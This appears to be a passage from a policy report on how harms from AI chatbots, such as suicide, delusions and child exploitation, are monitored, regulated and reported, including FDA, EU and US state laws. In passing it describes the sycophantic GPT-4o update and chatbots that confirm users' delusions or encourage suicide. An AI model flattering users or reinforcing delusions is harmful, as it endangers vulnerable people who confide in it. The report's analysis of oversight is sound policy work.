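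New medicines also go through trials, which give a first estimate of common harms and a reason to believe the benefits are worth the risk. General chatbots reach hundreds of millions of people without a clinical trial, so monitoring after release has to find common harms as well as rare ones, and regulators have no measured benefit to weigh against the harms.

### Stopping, comparing versions and staged releases

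The drug safety method of checking what happens when a patient stops and restarts a drug carries over fairly well to chatbots. Logs show exactly when someone stopped using the chatbot, whereas patients often misremember when they took their pills. But people with delusions may stop because they have gone into hospital, where they also get medication and sleep. Others stop at their worst point and would have improved anyway. The most useful cases are those where the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as an outage or a lost phone, and little else changed.

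Researchers can also randomly assign people to stop using a chatbot, as Zhao and colleagues did with ordinary ChatGPT users. They shouldn't ask someone who has recovered from psychosis to start using one again. Even with drugs, UMC says, restarting a suspected drug to see what happens is rarely ethical. But some people go back to the chatbot on their own, and if they had agreed beforehand to share their records, researchers could see whether symptoms returned and how soon.

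Comparing model versions needs care because users aren't assigned to them at random. Most of the chats in the 19 logs of delusional spirals were with GPT-4o, but it was also ChatGPT's default model for much of that time. To judge whether it was worse than other models, researchers would need to know how much similar people used each one. Comparing chats before and after a sudden change that affects everyone can help, because users don't choose which version they get. The flawed April 2025 update was such a change, but it lasted only a few days, and a delusion may take weeks to build.

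Software companies often release a new version to some users before others, which could give much better evidence if they choose those users at random. The two groups should then be similar in their ages, illnesses and the news they read, so any lasting difference in harm probably comes from the version. Drug companies can rarely run such large experiments after a medicine goes on sale.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new model raised that by a fifth, to 0.084%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test, a company would need about 620,000 users on the new model and as many on the old one. Each group would be less than 0.1% of 800 million users. If two thirds of the 0.07% were false positives, and these were equally common in both groups, the measured rise would be only about 7%. Each group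 would then need about 5 million users, which is still feasible for the largest companies.

A staged release would need nearly 60 million users in each group to detect a 20% rise in suicides within a month, assuming a base rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, and the company would have to learn about the deaths. Staged releases will therefore mostly measure signs of harm and the chatbot's replies, with hospital admissions or deaths added where a health service can link its records. A more talkative model may also attract more messages, which would give the classifier more chances to flag a user. Clinicians should check a sample of flags from both groups without knowing which model was involved.

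The company would be releasing the model anyway, and it would expose more people to any harm and learn less by releasing it to everyone at once. Some people will still object to using the public as test subjects. The experiment would be easier to defend if an independent board could see the results as they came in and stop the release when harm passed a preset limit.

### Regulating some chatbots as medical devices

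Some people would close the gap between medicines and chatbots by regulating certain chatbots as medical devices. Makers would then have to show evidence of safety before sale and report serious harms afterwards. In the United States, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. For a November 2025 meeting of its advisers, FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. That definition would cover a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression.

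A general chatbot that people choose to use as a therapist is much less likely to fit. The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That left out products such as ChatGPT, which are involved in most of the known cases.

The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a company that sells a mental health app, reports that there were none among the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices in September 2026. The agency has cleared narrower software, such as Motivista, a non-conversational prescription program for certain symptoms of schizophrenia.

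On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes FDA's discussion paper on the subject as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The page also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

As Lenz (2026) summarises the paper in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It might assess a product somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by checks in realistic or clinical use. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as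 repeated tests and clinicians' reviews of sample outputs. Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily make this trade, because it has offered something similar for other devices and been reluctant to follow through.

Under this approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product as people use it, not the underlying model alone, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. That makes sense for chatbots, since a model may behave well in its developer's app but badly as a romantic companion in another app. The law firm Katten adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model too, because a developer's change to the model could alter a mental health app even if the app's maker changed nothing.

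Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging products by risk but argues that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away.

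The argument for device rules is strongest for chatbots that offer treatment, because their users are likely to be ill and may use them in place of a doctor. It is weaker for general chatbots, because a company can't easily run a clinical trial of a product that also writes code and plans holidays, or repeat the trial for every update. Applying the rules according to a chatbot's intended use also gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims without changing how the chatbot replies to people who confide in it.

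Even before that argument is settled, a law could require any large chatbot company to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions that someone has linked to its product, whether or not the product counts as a medical device. Reiter points out that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, and suggests extending existing product safety systems to chatbots. California's expert report on frontier AI policy also recommended adverse event reporting for AI.

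## What AI companies publish, compared with social media transparency reports

AI companies regularly publish how many accounts they ban, how much child abuse material they report and how often governments ask for user data. No large AI company appears to publish a regular count of users who died, were hospitalized or lost touch with reality after using its chatbot. The figures they do publish follow a format that social media companies developed for public posts, which is poorly suited to private conversations.

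### What each company counts

| Company | Regular public figures | Harm to chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Child-exploitation reports, government requests, EU moderation data | No regular figures, but estimates of users in distress in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Bans, appeals, child-exploitation reports, government requests, EU moderation data | No regular figures, but occasional studies of sampled conversations |
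| Google | Child-exploitation reports and government requests across its services | No regular figures for Gemini |
| Meta | Moderation on its social networks, government requests | No regular figures for Meta AI |
| xAI | Privacy requests under Californian law | No regular figures |
| Character.AI | No comparable series | No regular figures, but some answers to an Australian regulator |

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports from January to June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and passes reports to the police. In the same period, OpenAI received 620 government requests for account information other than content, 146 for content such as conversations, and 28 emergency requests.

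All three kinds of request had roughly doubled or tripled since the second half of 2025. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and only one of 10 emergency requests. The totals can't show whether the other nine emergency requests were invalid, came too late or concerned accounts that didn't exist.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Neither total is broken down by reason, and Anthropic can ban people for anything from serious abuse to using Claude in an unsupported country, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bans involved threats of violence. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed, compared with about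 4% in late 2024. The increase may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

Anthropic's child safety figures are more informative because Anthropic separates them by type. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. (Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.) The total is 78 times the size of the last category, which most directly describes a child in danger. Anthropic also links to its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm but gives no numbers with it, though it could easily count how often Claude.ai shows its helpline banner.

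Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not what share involve AI, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Meta publishes detailed regular reports, but it designed them for posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publishes a page called a transparency report, which counts privacy requests, including 229,589 downloads of account data in 2025. The public learned more from a Senate inquiry. xAI sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 in part of 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026).

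Most of what the public knows about Character.AI also comes from outsiders. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, among a dozen companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

### How platform reports developed

In 2010, Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data. Other internet companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Later in the decade, after public anger about abuse and extremism, platforms also began to publish how much content they removed. TikTok started its voluntary reports in 2019, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site.

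AI companies have mostly copied these two kinds of figure. When Anthropic launched its transparency hub, it published figures on bans, appeals, reversed bans, reports to NCMEC and government requests, and called them a starting point. In July 2026 these were still the hub's main figures, though Anthropic had added EU data.

Enforcement counts are poor measures of harm. If a platform removes one million posts in one quarter and two million in the next, users may have posted twice as much abuse, the platform may have installed a better classifier, or a single spam attack may have caused the rise. To get around this problem, Facebook began publishing estimates of *prevalence* in 2018, meaning the share of views that are of posts that break its rules. Its staff estimate this share by reviewing a random sample of views. For early 2018, Facebook estimated that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views were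 of posts that broke its rules on nudity. Removing more posts doesn't lower prevalence unless people see fewer posts that break the rules.

Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. The 97.6% figure measures precision, which covers only posts the software acted on, so it doesn't measure how many violating posts stayed up.

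A chatbot company could copy Facebook's method by sampling replies, but the result would hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose a chatbot sends 10 billion replies a month, and 1,000 users each receive 3,000 that confirm a delusion. Those three million replies are 0.03% of the total, the same share as if three million users had each received one. A sample of views measures exposure well on a social network, where one bad post can reach a million people, but a chatbot may send thousands of bad replies to one person. A company should therefore publish the share of *users* who receive harmful replies, and how many receive them on, say, more than five days in a month.

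### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act made transparency reports mandatory for most online services. At least once a year, a company must report the orders it received from national authorities, notices about illegal content, the moderation it did on its own initiative and users' complaints about its decisions. It must also describe its automated tools, including their accuracy. Companies now enter the numbers in standard templates so that readers can compare services.

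Figures reported in a standard template can still be misread. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI explains that it counts two actions when it removes an item and closes the account. It also records warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count overstates how many people lost access. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or years. It received no member-state orders of the kind it had to report for 2025.

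The templates also have a gap for chatbots, because the Act defines content moderation as dealing with material that *users* provide. A company might complete every field correctly without counting any replies that encourage suicide, since its own model generated them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower still, because it covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The enforcement it describes includes blocking web addresses that lead to illegal material.

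ChatGPT now faces heavier duties because the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Designated services also have to report twice a year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, Search Engine Journal reports.

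It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to separate its functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network rather than its private messaging. But they see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

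A person who spends three months discussing a delusion may never trigger a search, so if the Commission accepts a risk assessment confined to search, OpenAI could meet its new duties without examining the conversations described in most of the lawsuits.

Audits should help, though the record on platforms is mixed. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the audits published for 2024 and 2025 and found that companies were still having trouble with the transparency reporting rules. Corrections can be easy to follow. For example, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), released in April, lists the version numbers and dates of both the new report and the February original.

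### OpenAI's 200 referrals and its promised report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. A conventional transparency report would not include these referrals because it counts requests from authorities, such as the 28 emergency requests OpenAI received in the first half of the year.

Rijo notes that OpenAI published the number but left out the countries and agencies involved, the kinds of threat, any arrests, the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, and figures for earlier quarters. Besides the Brazilian arrest, OpenAI linked to a news story about a cyberstalking case in Florida. These two cases show that some referrals have consequences, but not how often they do.

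Two hundred referrals could be too many or far too few. They would be 80% of the users considered if reviewers had looked at 250, but 1% if they had looked at 20,000. A higher number next quarter could mean that more users were planning violence, or only that OpenAI had more users, better software or a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI had loosened the wording of its criteria as recently as that April.

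OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, for July to December 2026, in early 2027, and promises updates every six months. The report will cover violence prevention and "other community safety issues", with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't listed the metrics or committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends, so it can decide which figures are relevant after seeing them. Naming the metrics in advance would take little effort and would make an awkward omission obvious.

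The most useful table in such a report would follow cases through the process: accounts flagged, accounts a person reviewed, cases considered for referral, referrals made, and what the police found. It should include the typical time between steps. OpenAI should also have someone reread a random sample of the cases it dismissed, and it should state whether suicide and delusions count as community safety issues. Readers will still have to wait until about mid-2027 for a second edition to compare with the first.

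An outside check would make the figures more credible. OpenAI already has four organisations evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It would be a modest extension to give one of them the referral records or to bring in a group with clinical expertise.

### How to read a published figure

A reader can learn a lot about any disclosure by asking what the company counted, out of how many, how it defined what it counted, how large the error is, what period the figure is compared with, and who checked it. OpenAI's child-exploitation figure is a useful example because the company has published more about it than about most of its numbers. The definitions below come from OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025, so they apply to 2026 only if the company hasn't changed them.

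| Question | OpenAI's 126,597 reports, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What was counted? | Reports to NCMEC. Several may concern one user or one image, and follow-up reports count too |
| Out of how many? | OpenAI gives no number of users, uploads or messages |
| By what definition? | Child sexual abuse material or child endangerment that OpenAI identified on its platforms |
| With what error? | OpenAI gives no rate of false reports or missed cases |
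| Compared with when? | 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024 |
| Checked by whom? | NCMEC receives the reports and can judge their quality, but it can't see what OpenAI missed |

Reports rose by 69% in a year and about 130-fold in two years, but ChatGPT also gained many users over that period. Ars Technica notes that the 2025 figure excluded Sora, OpenAI's video app, because it came out that September, whereas the 2026 figure may include it. The average report also covered fewer pieces of content, falling from more than three in early 2024 to about one a year later. OpenAI may have changed how it files reports, or its software may have begun finding a different kind of case.

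If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, there was roughly one report for every 7,100 of them over six months. This ratio isn't the share of users who broke the law, because one user can generate many reports and more people use ChatGPT over six months than in any one week.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI, and those reports contained nothing the police could use to find an offender or a victim. The 1.5 million total is therefore a very poor measure of how many people abused children with AI. OpenAI isn't on NCMEC's list of companies whose reports mostly lacked a usable location, which is some independent evidence that its reports were of reasonable quality that year.

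The 126,597 figure suggests that OpenAI sent considerably more reports than a year earlier. It may have found more offenders, searched more thoroughly or filed more reports on each case. The figure does not measure how many children were harmed, and it does not cover suicide or delusions.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

A company that measures harm creates evidence that others can use against it. When OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, the press reported that more than a million people a week showed suicidal intent on ChatGPT. Competitors that had published no such estimates did not get similar headlines. The Raine family's complaint relies on moderation scores for their son's messages, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely on what OpenAI's reviewers allegedly recommended. If nobody had reviewed the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, the families would find it harder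 to argue that the company knew of the danger.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and people suing the company have used it since.

Amazon sent about three quarters of the AI-linked reports to NCMEC because it searched its training data. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have looked cleaner. US law does little to correct this, because a company must report child abuse material that it becomes aware of but has no general duty to look for it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of that year's reports. Some of the others probably had little to find.

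Companies also have difficulty showing that their safeguards work, because prevented harm is much harder to count than harm that occurred. The *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, observes that the best safeguards stop abuse before it happens, which makes their effect difficult to measure.

Companies also have reasons to look for harms. Engineers can't fix a fault they haven't measured, and OpenAI had an embarrassing failure with GPT-4o partly because it had no release test for sycophancy. Courts can also hold a company responsible for dangers it should have discovered, so ignorance is an unreliable defence. Anthropic published an unflattering study of 1.5 million of its own conversations without any apparent legal duty. The opposing incentive probably discourages regular publication more than it stops companies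 from looking at all, but outsiders can't easily check this because they have no record of studies that companies never ran.

### Confidential reporting

One proposal is to let companies report harm in confidence. US pilots have sent accounts of their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Chatbot companies could report near misses in the same way. Outsiders wouldn't otherwise learn of these events, so the public would lose little from the secrecy.

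Keeping a report confidential is harder to defend after a death, because the family has a strong claim to know what happened and the company could meet its reporting duty in private while advertising its product as safe. Even if the body that receives the report promises confidentiality, a court may still be able to order the company to produce its own copy.

As a compromise, NCMEC keeps the details of cases confidential but publishes totals for each company and names those whose reports are consistently poor. In early 2026, it saw significant improvements from Amazon, the dating app Grindr and xAI, but didn't mention Character Technologies among them. Senator Chuck Grassley had also opened an inquiry into eight companies, including the three that improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC's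 list may therefore not be the only reason for the improvements.

### Legal protection for safety data

Another answer is to stop people from using safety research as evidence in court. A 2005 federal law provides a version of this for American hospitals. Analysis that a hospital prepares for a recognised patient safety organisation is generally privileged, meaning lawyers can't obtain it for a lawsuit, although the patient's medical records remain available.

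A similar distinction would work for chatbots if legislators defined it carefully. A company's later study of why its classifier missed a case could be privileged, while the conversations, the flags and the decisions staff made at the time would remain available to the court. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families could still demand the reviewers' recommendation from 2025, but not any investigation OpenAI had carried out for a safety body after the shooting.

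If safety studies were broadly privileged, company lawyers might label every awkward document a safety study. Families would then lose much of the evidence that they can now get only through lawsuits. The protection should therefore cover only work that a company submits to a regulator, and only if the company publishes the resulting rates. A company that met these conditions would lose nothing by investigating.

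Even with legal protection, a company that published an honest figure of 0.15% would look worse in headlines than a competitor that published no figure.

### Making measurement compulsory

If every large company has to measure the same harm in the same way, none of them is at a disadvantage for being the only one to measure it. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, supports legislation partly for this reason. It concludes that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety, and that new laws could make them disclose information that independent researchers need.

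Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent compulsory questions to four companion chatbot services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Most failed to direct users to support when conversations turned to suicide or self-harm. eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation and weren't checking both user messages and chatbot replies across all the relevant models. Companies in that position could truthfully have reported very few known harms, so eSafety learned more by asking how they looked for harms than it would have by asking what they had found.

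Requiring companies to report harms can also greatly increase the number of reports. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose by 323% between 2024 and 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law that required companies to report such cases. NCMEC considers the higher figure closer to the truth. Compulsory reporting on chatbots would probably cause a similar jump in its first years, and regulators should warn the public beforehand that more reports don't necessarily mean more harm.

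A law that required companies to publish only the percentage of users they flag as suicidal would still give them a reason to use a worse classifier. Suppose 0.15% of each of two chatbots' users are suicidal, and neither company's classifier produces false flags. If one classifier finds 80% of true cases and the other finds 40%, the companies will report 0.12% and 0.06%. The company with the worse classifier will appear to have half the rate of suicidal users, even though the true rates are the same.

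Regulators could prevent this by testing the classifiers themselves. They could give every company the same set of realistic conversations, without revealing which ones are true cases, and publish the share of true cases each company found beside the rate it reported. The test set would have to stay secret and change often, or companies would tune their software to it. It should include long conversations and conversations in languages other than English, since a classifier that works well on short English messages may miss most of the true cases in these.

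Better measurement also means that strangers read more private conversations, because somebody has to check what the software flagged and a sample of what it didn't. These users did nothing to invite the intrusion. Estimating recall is the most intrusive part, and a company could limit the intrusion by asking users to volunteer their chats for it. But volunteers won't be typical of all users, and people in crisis are among the least likely to sign up.

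## What US chatbot laws require companies to report

At least five US states will soon require chatbot companies to report or publish the same figure on suicide risk, the number of crisis referral notices they send. These notices point a user to a helpline. Companies can count them easily, but the total depends as much on how their software works as on how many users are in danger.

The laws mostly cover "companion chatbots". California defines these as AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, tools used only for business and video game characters that talk only about the game. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defends their inclusion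 on the grounds that people form intense attachments to them too. The "operator" is whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state, and it must comply with the law.

### California's count of crisis notices

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

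From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must give the number of crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. The report may include only these items and no personal information. A company that wanted to put the count in context by giving its number of users or conversations would have to publish that number elsewhere.

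Suppose three companies each handle 10 million conversations a year, of which 20,000 involve suicidal thoughts. Company A's classifier finds most of these but also flags many harmless conversations. Company B's classifier is stricter and misses most of them. Company C uses the same classifier as B but shows the notice five times in each flagged conversation.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
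|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations involving suicidal thoughts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, how many got a notice | 18,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmless conversations that got a notice | 12,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Notices per flagged conversation | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Notices reported to the state | 30,000 | 6,500 | 32,500 |
| Conversations involving suicidal thoughts with no notice | 2,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

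B and C each missed 14,000 conversations in which a user needed help. Readers who treat the notices as a measure of danger will think B has by far the safest chatbot, while those who treat them as a measure of help given will prefer C.

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would instead have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The first count has the same weakness as the count of notices, because a company that detects fewer cases will also report fewer. The second would at least have measured the chatbot's behaviour, but it would have needed a careful definition, because a chatbot that asks a distressed user directly about suicidal thoughts may be doing the right thing.

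The best simple option would have been to publish the number of both detections and notices. If a company detected 6,500 cases and issued 4,000 notices, the public could at least ask what happened in the other 2,500.

The draft also required regular independent audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, later wrote that legislators removed this requirement after companies showed how burdensome the audits would be and what confidential information they might expose.

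SB 243 leaves other details open that could make companies' counts hard to compare. It doesn't specify whether an operator should count notices to all its users or only to those in California. It requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define them. Anthropic's helpline banner also appears when users write fiction about suicide, so a company that did the same would report more notices than one that excluded fiction.

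The state may also struggle to notice which operators haven't reported. SB 243 doesn't create a register of operators, and an analysis of a later California bill, *SB 1119*, describes the number in the state as unknown. The analysis cites one estimate that more than 100 companion chatbot apps are in use worldwide. SB 243's own means of enforcement is a private lawsuit, in which someone injured by a violation can recover at least $1,000 for each one. A user who never saw a helpline number might have a case, but it's hard to see how anyone could prove that a missing annual report had injured them.

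### Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, became law in September 2026. *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla) reports that the Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow users under 18. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks the state's legislation, reproduces the enacted text.

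Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risk to children of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise its test results, explain its methods and document what it did to reduce the risks. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The operator must publish a "high-level" child safety policy, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state.

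Tying the assessment to releases makes sense because an update can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. But an update requires an assessment only if it "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it does it, and the operator makes that judgement first. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a company in that position might honestly conclude that nothing important had changed.

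The law does not require an operator to tell a parent when a child is at risk of suicide or self-harm, although Padilla's office described it as requiring this. When an operator decides that the threat is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to reach 988, the US crisis line, or a similar service.

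Stronger duties apply if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must notify a parent, where practicable, unless it already has. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, in a form that people outside the company can use, and it can't delete the account during that time. The duty to keep records also applies after an operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat, but not if it only offered the child the crisis line. The saved conversations could be very important to a family or coroner who learns about the chatbot months later, although the law doesn't give coroners any new right to them.

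This section applies when the operator knows of a death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, and that phrase is ambiguous. If it describes how the operator found out, a death would rarely qualify, because a child who has died can't report it in the chat, and an email from a parent might not count. If it describes why the child died, the operator might have to accept that its chatbot contributed before the duty applied, and few companies facing a lawsuit would do that. A sensible company would keep the records whenever anyone credibly reports a child's death.

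Adam's Law doesn't require operators to report a death to a state authority, but it creates two channels for other people to report harms. From July 2027, operators must let third parties report incidents to them directly, and by January 2028 the state attorney general must set up a way for consumers to submit complaints. The law doesn't set a deadline for operators to answer or require them to pass serious reports on to the attorney general, so a parent has reason to use both channels.

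Operators with chatbots already on the market have until January 2029 to get their first independent audit, and then need another every two years. They also need one before releasing a modification that their own assessment shows is riskier for children. The attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The operator also posts a high-level summary on its website. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032, which probably exempts most small companion apps until then, including some like those that Australia's regulator found had no safety staff.

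Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate law on registering AI auditors determines which one applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the auditor law passed on 9 September. If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as expected, the second version should apply. Unlike the first, that version does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

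Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, but only over certain duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on what the chatbot may say to children. Only prosecutors can enforce the law over a missing audit, a broken reporting channel or deleted records.

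The bill was considerably stronger in early July 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed it.

| | Version of 25 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified release |
| Telling parents with linked accounts | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or a crisis line instead |
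| Incident reports to the operator | Third parties could also see other people's reports | Third parties can submit reports |
| Audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | Every two years from 2029, with summaries to the attorney general |
| Attorney general's public report | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Researchers' access | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | None |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

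Some of these changes are reasonable. An annual assessment would miss a bad update released a month after it, and a public file of incident reports could expose children even without their names. Losing the attorney general's public report and the researchers' access does more damage, because nobody outside government will be able to compare audits across companies, and the public will have only the summaries companies write about themselves.

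### Which states receive reports

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

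At least three of the 12 require a regular report to a state authority, and two more require operators to publish their figures directly.

| State | Who receives the figures | What operators report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts them online | Number of crisis notices, and protocols | Every year from July 2027 |
| Colorado | Attorney general | Number of crisis notices, protocols, and other measures the attorney general chooses | Every year from July 2027 |
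| Hawaii | The health department's behavioural health administration | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Every year from January 2028 |
| Oregon | The public, on a website | Number of crisis referrals, and the protocol | By 31 December each year |
| Washington | The public, on the operator's website and in its app | Number of crisis notices, and the protocol | Under a law in effect from January 2027 |

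The Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) closely follows California's three-part report. An early version of Oregon's bill had a similar plan, with companies sending the report to the Oregon Health Authority, but the Oregon Legislative Assembly changed the bill so that companies publish it on a public website instead. The public may see the figures sooner that way, but no official is responsible for collecting them, checking them or noticing which companies haven't published any.

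Under Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), each report covers the calendar year before the year it is published. For example, an operator that posts its figures on December 31, 2027 would be reporting its count for 2026.

The states' totals also won't be comparable. Washington's law treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), so a company may issue a notice there that it wouldn't issue in California. Oregon's law covers only chatbots designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product doesn't fit this description, and report in California but not in Oregon.

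None of these five states' laws specifically requires operators to count deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions or delusions. An operator that learned of deaths linked to its chatbot could leave them out of its annual figures.

### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's law lets the attorney general require any further measures needed to judge whether an operator's safeguards work. On 11 August 2026, his office used this power to propose the most detailed reporting rules of any state. The office set a hearing for 26 October and promised a revised draft before then, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, so the final rules may differ.

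The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require each operator to report its number of crisis notices, its total number of conversations, and which of five size bands it falls into. The operator would also report its classifier's precision, which is the share of notices that went to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts or shown a risk of self-harm.

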